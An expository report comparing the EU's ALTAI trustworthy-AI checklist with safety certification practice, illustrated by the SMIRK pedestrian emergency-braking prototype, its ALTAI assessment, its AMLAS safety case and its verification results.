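# Trustworthy-AI Assessment and the Certification of Safety-Critical Systems

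## What trustworthiness assessment and safety certification each do

A trustworthiness assessment is a structured review of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against broad qualities such as fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability. Certification is a formal decision by an independent or official body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Ethicists, lawyers and AI researchers developed trustworthiness assessments, largely in the past decade. Certification is older and developed in industries such as aviation and rail, where a software fault can cause an aircraft to crash or let two trains onto the same stretch of track.

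Trustworthiness assessment and safety certification now apply to some of the same machines. Engineers call a system *safety-critical* if its failure can kill or injure people or do grave damage. Manufacturers want to put *learned components* into such systems, meaning parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from code written to a specification. A typical example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image. Nobody wrote down the rule by which it tells a pedestrian from a lamp post, so nobody can check the code against that rule. A company that wants to sell a car with such a network in its braking system can expect questions from both trustworthiness assessors and safety certifiers.

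### The European guidelines and the ALTAI checklist

Much of the vocabulary of trustworthy AI comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in June 2018. The group published draft ethics guidelines that December, took in more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. On its definition, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements. In the summary that the European Commission gives in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), they come to this:

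- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone keeps proper oversight of the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and has a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls the quality of data and access to it.
- Transparency: people can trace and understand the system's decisions, and know that they are dealing with an AI and what its limits are.
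- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, whatever their disability.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, future generations included, and takes the environment into account.
- Accountability: someone answers for the system and its outcomes, auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress.

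Physical safety thus shares one line of the seven with security, accuracy and reliability.

Developers need more than a list of requirements to know what to do in practice, so the guidelines came with a trial set of questions. According to Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members from universities, industry and politics, and piloted its work with more than 350 stakeholders in 2019. The group published the revised questions on 17 July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

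ALTAI is a self-assessment questionnaire. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, which discusses its use for hospital tools, counts 63 questions and warns that a plain yes or no is not enough. The expert group recommends that a mixed team of developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers fill it in. The team should first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights separately. It may leave out questions that do not fit the system and add others. A web version, built at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork, turns the answers into a spider diagram and a list of recommended improvements, though Radclyffe and colleagues point out that users cannot see how much each answer counts.

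The same reviewers think highly of ALTAI overall. They argue that it moved the discussion from principles to procedures and that it covers nearly the whole range of concerns, with more questions on robustness and safety than under any other heading. Two of their criticisms matter a great deal for dangerous machines. ALTAI has no weighting by risk, so a program that allocates seats on an aircraft and a program that helps to fly it face the same questions and scoring. Organisations also assess their own systems. When ALTAI appeared, the legal news site Inside Global Tech (2020) noted that it was not mandatory and that companies had no scheme for signalling that they had followed it.

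ALTAI is typical of its kind in this respect. In *Ethical AI Governance*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) reviewed 392 papers on evaluating trustworthy AI and drew their main findings from 34 of them. They found that the field depends mainly on self-assessment and that the most common methods were still conceptual. Evaluators measured different things in different ways, even in similar industries. McCormack and Bendechache call for acceptable thresholds for each kind of use, which a safety engineer would set first.

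### Certification as a chain of steps

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines safety in the use of AI as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm." Engineers have long used this definition, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs risk assessment on European railways, contains nearly the same words. Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Certification is the procedure by which a maker shows that the risk is low enough. The details differ between industries, but the steps come in roughly the same order. The maker defines the system's use, finds the hazards, grades them, sets requirements, builds the system, verifies it, argues that it is safe, and obtains independent approval, which it must obtain again after a change. One example is a car that brakes by itself when its camera detects a pedestrian.

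The maker begins by writing down where and when the system is meant to work: on which roads, up to what speed, in what light and weather. This is the *operational design domain*. François Terrier, who directs research programmes at the French institute CEA List, treats it in *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) as a key to specifying an AI system formally. It is especially useful when a component is learned, because nobody can check a specification like "recognise a pedestrian" line by line. Habli calls this gap between what people want from an AI and what its developers can write down *under-specificity*. Stating the operating conditions narrows the gap somewhat. A network that must cope with dry roads in daylight is still poorly specified, but far less so than one that must cope with all conditions.

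The next step is to identify the *hazards*, the states of the system that can lead to harm. Habli gives the example of misreading a "slow down" sign in fog. For the braking car, the obvious hazard is that it does not brake and hits somebody. The other is that it brakes hard for no reason on a motorway and the car behind runs into it. A team that thinks only about how many pedestrians its network finds may well miss the motorway case, and may make it worse by tuning the network to be more sensitive. On the railways, the company that proposes a change has to keep a hazard record, which lists each hazard, the measures against it and the organisation responsible for those measures.

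The engineers then assign each hazard an *integrity level*, which sets how rigorous development and checking must be according to the harm a failure could do. Industrial and rail engineers call these safety integrity levels (SIL), car makers call them automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), and aircraft makers call them development assurance levels (DAL). The engineers derive the safety requirements from the hazards and their levels, and state some in words and others in numbers. One requirement for the car might be that unprovoked hard braking occurs no more than once in a set number of hours of driving.

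Building and verifying the system depend on *traceability*, the documented links in both directions between each requirement and the design, code and tests that meet it. The learned component is hardest to fit into the established method at this stage. Terrier observes that an engineer can justify any value in a conventional program by pointing to the requirement that produced it. This is generally impossible with a neural network, both because the record is missing and because nobody formalised the task. Testing is of limited help, since the space of possible inputs is enormous and engineers have no good measure of how much of it a set of tests covers. In other critical software, mathematical proof partly makes up for the limits of testing. For a network without a formal specification, Terrier sees room for narrower proofs, for instance that the output stays stable when the brightness of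 the image varies within stated bounds.

ALTAI also has questions on traceability, but the expert group uses the word differently, to mean that the organisation can find out afterwards which data and which model led to a given decision. A log of every braking event would help considerably with this, but it would not connect any of the network's weights to a requirement.

The maker must then assemble the evidence. In several industries the result is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Habli values the safety case because it makes implicit reasoning explicit, so that others can question whether the evidence is sufficient and the assumptions hold. Aviation uses a different process for the same purpose. According to *Aircraft certification*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the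 applicant agrees a list of requirements with the agency, proposes a way to show compliance with each, and then demonstrates compliance through analysis, simulation, and tests on the ground and in flight. The agency allows five years for a large aircraft and will extend the period if necessary.

Independent approval is the step most people think of when they hear the word "certified", but it varies more than the word suggests. EASA's experts do not repeat all the applicant's work, and how closely they examine it depends on the risk. On the railways, an accredited or officially recognised assessment body judges how the company managed the risks and whether the results are sound. That body may be part of the company, provided it is independent and competent. Approval can also apply to either a product or an organisation. EASA certifies the aircraft type and separately approves the organisation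 that designs it, which according to EASA's *From idea to the sky* must show that it has the right procedures, competencies and resources. Approval of a company's procedures is fairly indirect evidence about its products.

An approval also does not cover every later change. A modification to an aircraft type needs its own approval. Under the European Commission's rail rules, the company itself judges whether a change that affects safety is significant, using criteria that include the worst credible failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, and whether staff could monitor or reverse it. If the change is significant, the company must repeat the risk process and the independent assessment. These rules suit equipment that changes every few years, but a developer can retrain a neural network overnight, and the new version may differ so much from the old one that the old evidence no longer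 applies.

### Acceptable to users, qualified by engineers

Terrier traces the gap between the two practices to the people behind them, and distinguishes two viewpoints on trust in AI. The first, centered on use, concerns whether people will accept the system, and covers explanations for the user, transparency, fairness and the effect on society. The second, centered on engineering, concerns whether the system can qualify for a given field of use, and covers operating safety, reliability, cybersecurity, robustness, uncertainty and traceability. Similar words can hide this difference. For example, a driver wants to know why the car just braked, while an engineer wants to predict when it will brake next. Terrier considers the two viewpoints interdependent and thinks a trustworthy system needs both. But he gives the engineering viewpoint precedence in setting up certification for critical systems,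 and he criticizes the AI community for paying too little attention to safety standards.

Three years later, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study with practitioners, found the same division. Safety-critical fields had formal assurance frameworks, while firms in enterprise services mostly worked out their checks as they went along. One interviewee in financial analytics treated the AI "as a junior developer" and had several models check one another. The safety-critical fields had problems too, and a participant who works on an automotive AI standard named the lag in methods as the central one.

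ALTAI includes the question "Did you put in place a process to continuously measure and assess risks?" A certifier would instead require independently checked evidence that a specific failure is rarer than the limit.

The maker of the braking car can honestly answer yes to ALTAI's question after holding some workshops and starting a risk register that somebody updates every month. The answer would be the same whether the car braked for no reason once a week or once in a thousand years, because it doesn't depend on the failure rate. To satisfy the certifier, the maker has to name the failure, state a limit on its rate, specify the conditions in which the limit applies, gather enough evidence to judge whether the car meets it, and submit all of this to an assessor who can reject it. The limits can be very strict. In the rail regulation, a "highly improbable" failure is one that occurs at most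 once in a billion operating hours.

The expert group did address hazards in ALTAI, which has questions on design faults and their consequences, levels of safety criticality, matching testing to the reliability that the use demands, duplicate systems, and fresh reviews after a change. A safety engineer would recognise most of the chain in these questions. But they come with no limit that the answers have to meet, and no one outside the project decides whether the answers are good enough.

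### Four meanings of accountability

Accountability appears in both traditions, and the word covers at least four arrangements. Suppose the car brakes on a motorway with nothing ahead of it and the driver behind is hurt. The maker is accountable in one sense if independent examiners can audit the system's logs, training data and development records. It is accountable in a second sense if the injured driver has a way to seek redress. In a third sense, accountability means that a named party signed a statement, before the car went on sale, that the braking system met its requirements. The fourth sense is legal liability, which means a court can make somebody pay or punish them.

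ALTAI deals mainly with audit and redress. The High-Level Expert Group on AI holds that independent auditors should be able to examine safety-critical applications, and it includes a question on "redress by design", which means arrangements made from the outset to detect and correct wrong decisions. The definition includes wrong decisions made by a system that is working perfectly, a useful point for engineers who are used to looking for faults. The group also acknowledges in its glossary that accountability may be legally binding or only an ethical standard.

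Certification's greatest strength is that someone must formally vouch for the system. EASA's *21.A.11 Scope* includes a declaration of compliance among an aircraft designer's procedures. On the railways, the company that proposes a change is responsible for the whole risk process, must ensure that its suppliers manage their risks too, and formally accepts the change as safe on the basis of the assessor's report. ALTAI calls for no comparable declaration. A signature leaves a record of who vouched for what, although liability still depends on the law and on what a court finds after an accident. The expert group disclaims liability for any damage that results from relying on ALTAI and does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements.

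### The charge against the frameworks, and the reply

A safety engineer may harshly conclude from this that the trustworthiness frameworks leave out independently checked evidence that each dangerous failure is rare enough, even though lives depend on it. On this view, an organisation could complete such an assessment carefully, score well, and still have almost nothing to show a certifier.

Defenders of the trustworthiness frameworks can reply that these were never meant to certify safety-critical systems, as the documents themselves often state. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, does not aim to replace existing assessment procedures for conventional IT systems. It leaves out matters such as code quality because it concentrates on risks peculiar to AI. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy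 Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) states that it is "not itself a functional-safety standard". (Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, including failing in a safe way.) Its measurements, such as how often an AI agent takes an unsafe action, could still serve as evidence in a functional-safety analysis. On this view, assessment and certification do different jobs, and ALTAI should not be faulted for failing to certify brakes.

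"Rare enough" is a judgement about which risks are acceptable, and Habli asks to whom they are acceptable and given what other considerations. His question counts against the engineers, because a braking system could meet its overall limit while the remaining danger fell mostly on one group of pedestrians. He thinks treating safety in isolation from fairness is counterproductive, and the trustworthiness frameworks are much more useful for assessing fairness than a failure rate is.

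The division of labour is less settled than the reply makes it sound. Some people who work on trustworthy AI want certification of their own. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that internal processes and unverified disclosures cannot earn trust, and compare relying on them to taking a car dealer's word that a car is safe. They propose a certificate that shows buyers and investors the good an AI system does in practice, but it would not by itself put a bound on any particular failure. The expert group included safety among its seven requirements and mentioned safety-critical applications, so a developer of such a system has good reason to use the checklist. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) did so in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, where they tried ALTAI on a driver-assistance system that relies on machine learning and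 found it "largely applicable".

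## An emergency braking system assessed with the EU's trustworthy-AI checklist

In 2021, Borg and colleagues applied ALTAI to SMIRK, an open-source research prototype that brakes for pedestrians. They wanted to know whether the checklist is concrete enough to help engineers in the middle of a car project, and what design a braking system would need to satisfy it. The study is dated, and one of the two car safety standards it relies on existed only in preliminary form at the time. It is still worth reading closely because the researchers answered the checklist question by question for a machine that can injure people.

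### The system, its supplier and its assessors

SMIRK combines a radar, a camera and a neural network called YOLOv3 that detects objects in images. When the radar picks up something that the car would hit in less than four seconds, the software sends a camera image to the network. If the network finds a pedestrian, the car brakes. A mechanism that Borg and colleagues call a *safety cage* also checks the image. It combines a learned test of how closely the image resembles the training data with fixed rules, such as one that checks whether the scene would break the laws of physics. If the image is too unusual, SMIRK discards the network's output and prompts the driver to take over.

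Because the driver is in charge of the car at all times, the team concluded at a hazard workshop that braking for no reason is a worse problem than missing a pedestrian. A driver can still brake for somebody SMIRK has missed, but can do little about a sudden stop.

The paper is inconsistent about the purpose of the safety cage, which it describes in one passage as dealing with missed pedestrians and in another as reducing false alarms. The false-alarm account fits the design better, because rejecting a strange image prevents the car from braking for something that isn't there. But if the image did contain a pedestrian, SMIRK no longer brakes for them, and the driver has less than four seconds to react.

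SMIRK had no commercial maker, so the assessment used a fictional supplier, Company X, that develops the system for a large carmaker. It also outlined four versions of the product. The simplest works on a straight road in perfect conditions with a single pedestrian, and its network is trained only on simulated images. The first commercial release handles bends, weather and several pedestrians. A later version uploads data to the cloud every night, and the last one also retrains its network inside the car.

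Eight people carried out the assessment in three stages. Two from Lund University studied ALTAI and the SMIRK documents and drafted the answers. Two from the Swedish research institute RISE then revised the draft with them and brought in an ethical perspective. Finally, four people from the engineering company Infotiv reviewed the result from an industrial point of view.

### Which questions applied

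The authors kept most of ALTAI. The table shows what they set aside under each of the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Questions kept | Questions set aside, with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Over-reliance, interference with the driver, oversight | Mistaking the system for a human, attachment, addiction, manipulation: SMIRK has no social contact with the driver |
| Technical robustness and safety | All | None |
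| Privacy and data governance | All | None |
| Transparency | Tracing decisions and explaining them on request | Informing users about purpose, benefits and limits: this is the carmaker's job |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unfair bias, consulting affected groups | Accessibility: the carmaker designs the driver's controls and displays |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | All: one braking function has only a marginal and indirect effect |
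| Accountability | Audit and risk management | Redress: the driver remains responsible |

Many of these exclusions follow from how the car industry works. A supplier sells a module to a carmaker, and the carmaker decides what the driver sees. A dashboard light showing whether SMIRK is within its operational design domain would help to prevent over-reliance, but Company X can only pass the signal on. This division of work is reasonable, but it means that nobody in the study answers for the carmaker, even though the driver of a car that may miss pedestrians needs to know its limits.

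Two of the exclusions seem hasty. The excluded accessibility questions include one on whether some groups might be "disproportionately affected by the outcomes" of the system. This question applies directly to pedestrians and has nothing to do with dashboards. However, the assessment covers much of the same ground under unfair bias, so the exclusion left out less than it seems to.

The other is the blanket exclusion of societal and environmental well-being. In *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) applied ALTAI to self-driving cars for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They kept this requirement and discussed emissions and jobs at length. They expect no job losses from cars that still need a driver, which supports part of the exclusion for SMIRK. But ALTAI also asks about an AI system's energy use, and the last version of SMIRK would retrain a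 neural network in every car every night.

### The general-safety questions and the certificate

ALTAI's five main questions on general safety are about defining risks and risk levels, identifying threats and their consequences, matching testing to the reliability needed, providing backup for faults (such as a duplicate system), and reviewing the system again after a change.

Borg and colleagues answer the first question by pointing to ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Company X would rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver could control it, then combine these ratings into an ASIL. Because SMIRK relies on machine learning, Company X would also need to follow ISO 21448, which supplements ISO 26262. Borg and colleagues answer the other four questions in one sentence, saying that certification to these two standards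 would cover them, perhaps with the prompts in a third standard, UL 4600, as a checklist.

That sentence leaves out SMIRK's dependence on both of its sensors. The design has one radar and one camera, and the car brakes only if the radar detects an obstacle and the network then finds a pedestrian in the camera image. If either sensor fails, SMIRK can't brake for a pedestrian. The question about duplicate systems could have led to a useful discussion of this, but the paper leaves it to the future certifier.

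They take the question about changes more seriously elsewhere in the study. They cite a well-known machine-learning principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", by which nobody can improve one part of a network's behaviour and be sure that the rest stays the same. Company X would therefore run a series of automated statistical tests on every newly trained network. In the last version, each car would run these tests overnight, without an engineer. Fernández Llorca and Gómez think that such learning on the road is unlikely because of its cost and safety risk, and that a substantial change to a learned component may require new tests of the vehicle.

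Borg and colleagues conclude that "appropriate safety and security certification would be sufficient for ALTAI." They evidently mean the questions on robustness and safety, since they treat data governance as a major task of its own. Within those limits the conclusion is plausible, because a certified supplier has already named its hazards, graded them and gathered evidence, and can answer all five questions from its files. Answering the questions is not sufficient for certification, however, because a supplier that has done only that has no such files to show a certifier.

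According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, the results serve only to identify areas for improvement. ALTAI's designers did not intend them as evidence for a certifier. Borg and colleagues see a similarity to safety engineering, where developers must also argue for themselves that they have done enough. In safety engineering, however, an independent assessor judges the argument.

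The certificate was also hypothetical. The study says Company X "must" obtain it, but acknowledges that standard practices under ISO 26262, such as code review, do not suit a learned component. The study therefore relies on a future certificate to answer ALTAI's hardest questions, before engineers had settled how a neural network could earn one.

### Accountability and the question of redress

The accountability questions cover whether outsiders can audit the system and report problems, whether third parties oversee ethical concerns, and whether the organisation gives staff risk training, has considered an ethics board, keeps checking itself against ALTAI, and has built in redress. Borg and colleagues found most of these questions repetitive. In their view, the audit questions duplicate those on transparency, and much of the risk management belongs under safety. The ALTAI website, however,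 lists the avoidance of overlaps and duplicate questions among the improvements made after the pilot.

According to the paper, the audit questions do add one thing, the perspective of a third party. This matters considerably for a safety-critical system. A developer that keeps excellent logs for its own engineers has met the transparency questions, but an outside auditor also needs access to those logs and enough expertise to use them. Fernández Llorca and Gómez consider independent audits necessary for self-driving cars but warn that few people were yet qualified to do them, so internal audits would matter a great deal at first. Company X would use external auditors for its ISO 26262 evidence, but it has no ethics board.

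The paper rejects only one accountability question outright, the one on redress. It argues that the driver remains ultimately responsible in a car with driver assistance, so Company X need not build in any means of redress.

The responsibility argument works fairly well for a missed pedestrian, because the driver should have been watching the road and the injured person can claim against the driver or the driver's insurer. It works badly for unprovoked braking, which the team's workshop identified as the main hazard. The driver did nothing to cause the braking, and the team notes that SMIRK has no procedure for aborting a braking decision once made.

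It also covers only part of what ALTAI means by redress by design, which includes finding and correcting wrong decisions. Holding the driver liable may compensate the person in the car behind, but Company X will not learn from it that its network mistakes a certain kind of road sign for a person. The team had considered this problem under human oversight. SMIRK could identify missed pedestrians by comparing its decisions with the driver's braking, but it could identify false alarms only if drivers had a way to report them, such as a button. The two versions without a network connection have no such feature, and one of them is the first commercial release.

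Proving what happened is also difficult. Fernández Llorca and Gómez observe that an accident victim trying to prove that a self-driving car was defective needs the same information and expertise as an auditor, which would make claims complex and costly. Shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer would help. Their argument concerns cars without a responsible driver, so it applies only partly to SMIRK. Still, if the police blamed a driver using SMIRK for a pile-up, the driver would need the supplier's logs to show that the car braked by itself.

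### Pedestrians, privacy and data

ALTAI helped the team most with matters that a hazard analysis can easily miss, such as whether the network detects all pedestrians equally well. Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite two early studies of this. In one, pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults and women more often than men. In the other, detectors were less precise for people with darker skin. Both studies were preliminary and looked only at detection, but such a difference in a braking system would make some people more likely to be run over.

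The plan for SMIRK is a decent start. Company X would consult elderly people, wheelchair users, ethnic minorities and children's representatives about its data, and would test the network with a bias toolkit from IBM. The list of groups that the data must include comes from UL 4600, so safety standards already addressed the subject to some extent. The sampling is the weak point, because Borg and colleagues propose to follow the average make-up of the EU population. Such a sample contains few wheelchair users, possibly too few to train the network well or to measure how often it misses them. They also define fairness as an absence of unwanted bias that systematically favours privileged groups, but do not specify how large a difference in miss rates would be acceptable.

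The system also raises privacy concerns, because a car's camera records faces, and sometimes clothing or buildings that reveal a person's religion or politics. Company X would encrypt the images, obscure faces automatically, and log who opened the dataset and why. It would keep every version of the data so that it could find and delete a person's images on request. The safety engineers could also use this record to see which images a given network was trained on.

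Privacy and fairness can also conflict. The paper suggests that obscuring faces supports fairness because it hides characteristics such as ethnicity. But engineers need to know pedestrians' age or skin tone to compare miss rates between groups. Fernández Llorca and Gómez recommend methods that remove a person's identity but preserve the characteristics that matter for the task.

### How much the study can show

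The assessors were judging their own prototype. All eight had taken part in workshops of the SMIRK project, and Infotiv's review, though useful, came from people on the same team. No outside assessor checked the answers. Many of the answers also describe what a fictional company, Company X, would do. In the paper, this company has a data protection officer, trained staff and a privacy management certificate.

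The study is therefore good evidence about whether ALTAI's questions make sense to people who build braking systems, but weak evidence about whether using ALTAI makes those systems safer. Testing that would require giving the checklist to a team with a flawed product and seeing whether the team found the flaws.

### The revisions they asked for, and what followed

Borg and colleagues recommended separate versions of ALTAI for different stages of a project, since many of the questions read as if the product were already complete. They also recommended editions for particular sectors, written by ethicists and engineers together. Finally, they recommended improving the structure by splitting up the overloaded requirement on robustness and safety, removing repetitions and numbering every question.

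The ALTAI list appears not to have been officially revised. In June 2026 its website still presented the version developed between 2018 and 2020 and mentioned no later one. Other groups have made their own adaptations.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) comes closest to meeting the first request. It covers power grids, railways and air traffic, and turns ALTAI's questions into requirements for the design phase. It adds a form of risk analysis from natural disaster management, in which engineers can reduce the hazard, people's exposure to it or their vulnerability. The worked example is GridOptions, a control-room tool that recommends ways to prevent overloaded power lines over the next 24 hours. The paper concludes that ALTAI still needs further specialisation for critical systems. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector*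 (2024) applies ALTAI later, at the end of development, to check the finished system.

Versions of the checklist for the car industry have been available since about the time of the SMIRK study. Andrews and Veljanova (2021), in *Applying the HLEG's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, presented VERDI, a catalogue of criteria for partially automated cars that draws on ALTAI and on studies in law, ethics, sociology and psychology. One of its six core areas covers both physical safety and the security of software and data. More recently, a European project called AITHENA produced checklists for automated vehicles and standard documents for describing datasets and models. CCAM's *Trustworthy AI for automated mobility* presents them as aligned with ALTAI. There are now enough of these efforts to cause confusion. Naranjo, Aranjuelo and colleagues, in *Design and Implementation of a Data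 Model for AI Trustworthiness Assessment*, write that the various initiatives use uncoordinated concepts, and that the confusion is especially serious for vehicles because nearly all their functions are safety-critical.

Companies that run power grids, railways and air traffic management have also answered the questionnaire, and *Application of the ALTAI tool* collects their responses. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the AI4REALNET project has defined 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios for the same three fields. It also simulates cyberattacks and failures to test how robust an AI system is. Results from such tests would be more useful to a certifier than a completed questionnaire.

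*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework that follows ALTAI's requirements, separates robustness from human safety, as Borg and colleagues wanted. But many of its safety measures concern sorting content into risk categories and filtering out what is prohibited. These measures suit a chatbot but offer little to a team whose car brakes for obstacles that aren't there.

Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, instead applied safety engineering to ethics. They object that ALTAI lacks quantitative measures for qualities such as fairness. In their method, the assessor treats a loss of fairness as engineers treat a crash and works backwards to the actions that could cause it. The assessor then assembles the equivalent of a safety case for experts or regulators to check. They tried the method on software that shortlists job applicants.

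## A safety case for the same braking system

The ALTAI assessment of SMIRK left its hardest safety questions to certification, but nobody had certified the system. A year later, the same research project tried to produce the evidence an assessor would want. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for SMIRK's learned component, along with the source code, test reports and 185 gigabytes of image data. They believe it is the first fully open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. The safety case consists of 34 items, mostly documents and datasets, even though SMIRK only encounters one pedestrian at a time.

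### The AMLAS method

The project followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, which run alongside the component's development. If a later stage reveals a problem, the developers return to an earlier one.

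| Stage | Work required | What the SMIRK team produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out how the component could contribute to the system's hazards, and give it its share of the safety requirements | A system description, an operational design domain and two hazards |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn that share into measurable requirements on the model | Twelve requirements |
| 3. Data | State what the data must be like, then collect three separate datasets | Twenty data requirements and the images |
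| 4. Learning | Train the model, log the design choices and run internal tests | A pedestrian detector, an anomaly detector and a development log |
| 5. Verification | Have people who did not build the model test it on data that played no part in its development | A verification report by engineers from Infotiv |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model in the system, test the whole and log the errors to expect | 38 simulated driving scenarios and an error log |

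Each stage ends with an argument, for which AMLAS supplies a template. The template uses Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing an argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence, such as a test report, at the bottom. SMIRK's main claim is that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it within the operational design domain. Under it, the development branch claims that the requirements are valid, that the data and training were adequate, and that independent tests show the model meets the requirements. The deployment branch claims that the component still meets the requirements inside the car and that the system copes with the errors the team predicted. A main purpose of drawing the tree is to let critics challenge each claim separately.

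The tree also includes an explicit assumption that the engineers correctly worked out what the component must do for the whole system to be safe. AMLAS covers only the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues treat acceptable risk as an input that domain experts or regulations must supply. Developers can therefore use AMLAS to show whether a model meets a given limit on failures, but not to set that limit.

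### From two hazards to twelve requirements

The team rated the severity and controllability of the two hazards from its workshop. A missed pedestrian has very high severity but also high controllability. Braking for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls *ghost braking*, has high severity and very low controllability. The published case does not give the exposure ratings or the ASILs that ISO 26262 would require.

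A single system requirement covers both by stating that SMIRK must brake "if and only if" it is about to hit a pedestrian. The team split this into two requirements on the learned component. For the "if", the component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds. For the "only if", it must reject images that do not resemble the training data.

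The second translation is less exact than it appears, because SMIRK will accept an object that resembles a pedestrian closely enough and reject a real pedestrian who looks unusual.

Six of the remaining requirements put numbers on performance:

- The component identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces false positives at a rate of no more than 0.1% per image within 80 metres, or one in a thousand images.
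- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.
- It locates pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.
- It processes at least ten images a second.

The last four concern robustness. The component must perform as required throughout the operational design domain, and must identify pedestrians of any size or appearance in any upright pose. The word "upright" excludes anyone sitting or lying on the road.

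The 93% comes from the AMLAS guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues use it in an example performance requirement. Many of the other requirements adapt those in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). Borg and colleagues confirmed the accuracy figure for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and again in system tests. This shows that the figure is achievable, but not that it is safe. They did not derive the 93% from a tolerable number of deaths or rear-end collisions.

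### The data

Requirements on data partly make up for the missing specification of a learned component. Under AMLAS, the data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For SMIRK, relevant images show a road from the car's viewpoint, and a complete set includes pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. Balance concerns gender and age. Accuracy requires, among other things, that the box marking a pedestrian contains the whole body. A matrix links these requirements to those on the model. This restores some traceability to the dataset, but not to the network's weights.

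All the images come from ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. The team ran each of eight animated human figures through the same 616 scenarios, varying speed, angle and distance. To represent objects that SMIRK should not brake for, the team used five plain shapes (a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder), with 20 scenarios each.

The team then divided the figures among the three datasets. The network was trained on two men, one woman and the cylinder. Internal tests used another man and woman, with the sphere and the cone. The verification data contained a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker, with the cube and the pyramid. The split was demanding because neither of the earlier datasets included a child. But the verification results for each group come from a single figure.

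The same project had promised in its ALTAI assessment to consult wheelchair users and ethnic minorities. The team could vary only the gender and age of the figures in the simulator's catalogue, and every child in it is a boy. The team based the mix of figures on pedestrian deaths in Sweden, then raised the share of women from 31% to 37.5% to counter a possible bias.

### What the tests found

The project's main contribution was SMIRK's safety cage, which the verification results showed was necessary but had drawbacks. The cage relies mainly on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects an image if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The team switched this check off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

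| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the safety cage, the detector produced twice as many false positives as the limit allows. The cage reduced them by more than 90% and rejected every cube and pyramid. Most of the remaining false positives were detections of distant children with inaccurate bounding boxes, and braking for those children would be correct.

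In exchange, the number of misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, which is still under the 7% limit. The requirement on sequences, as written, allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, whereas the test report applies a limit of 3%. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but with the safety cage on, it fails the sequence requirement as originally worded.

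The results by pedestrian group are more worrying, and Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome. The detector missed the child in about a quarter of the images taken from more than 80 metres away, where he covers only a few pixels, but no requirement applies at that range. Within 80 metres it identified him 99.4% of the time, even with the safety cage on.

They do not discuss the road worker. Before the safety cage was added, the detector missed him in 54 images, fewer than for either of the other two figures. With the cage on, that number rose to 2,600, while misses of the woman rose only from 74 to 87. The cage was probably rejecting his work clothes, since none of the three adults in the training data wore anything similar.

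All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. Because every pedestrian figure went through the same scenarios, the road worker should appear in about a third of the images at that range, which puts his miss rate between 8% and 9%, above the 7% limit. The overall average does not show this, and road workers are pedestrians a car is likely to meet.

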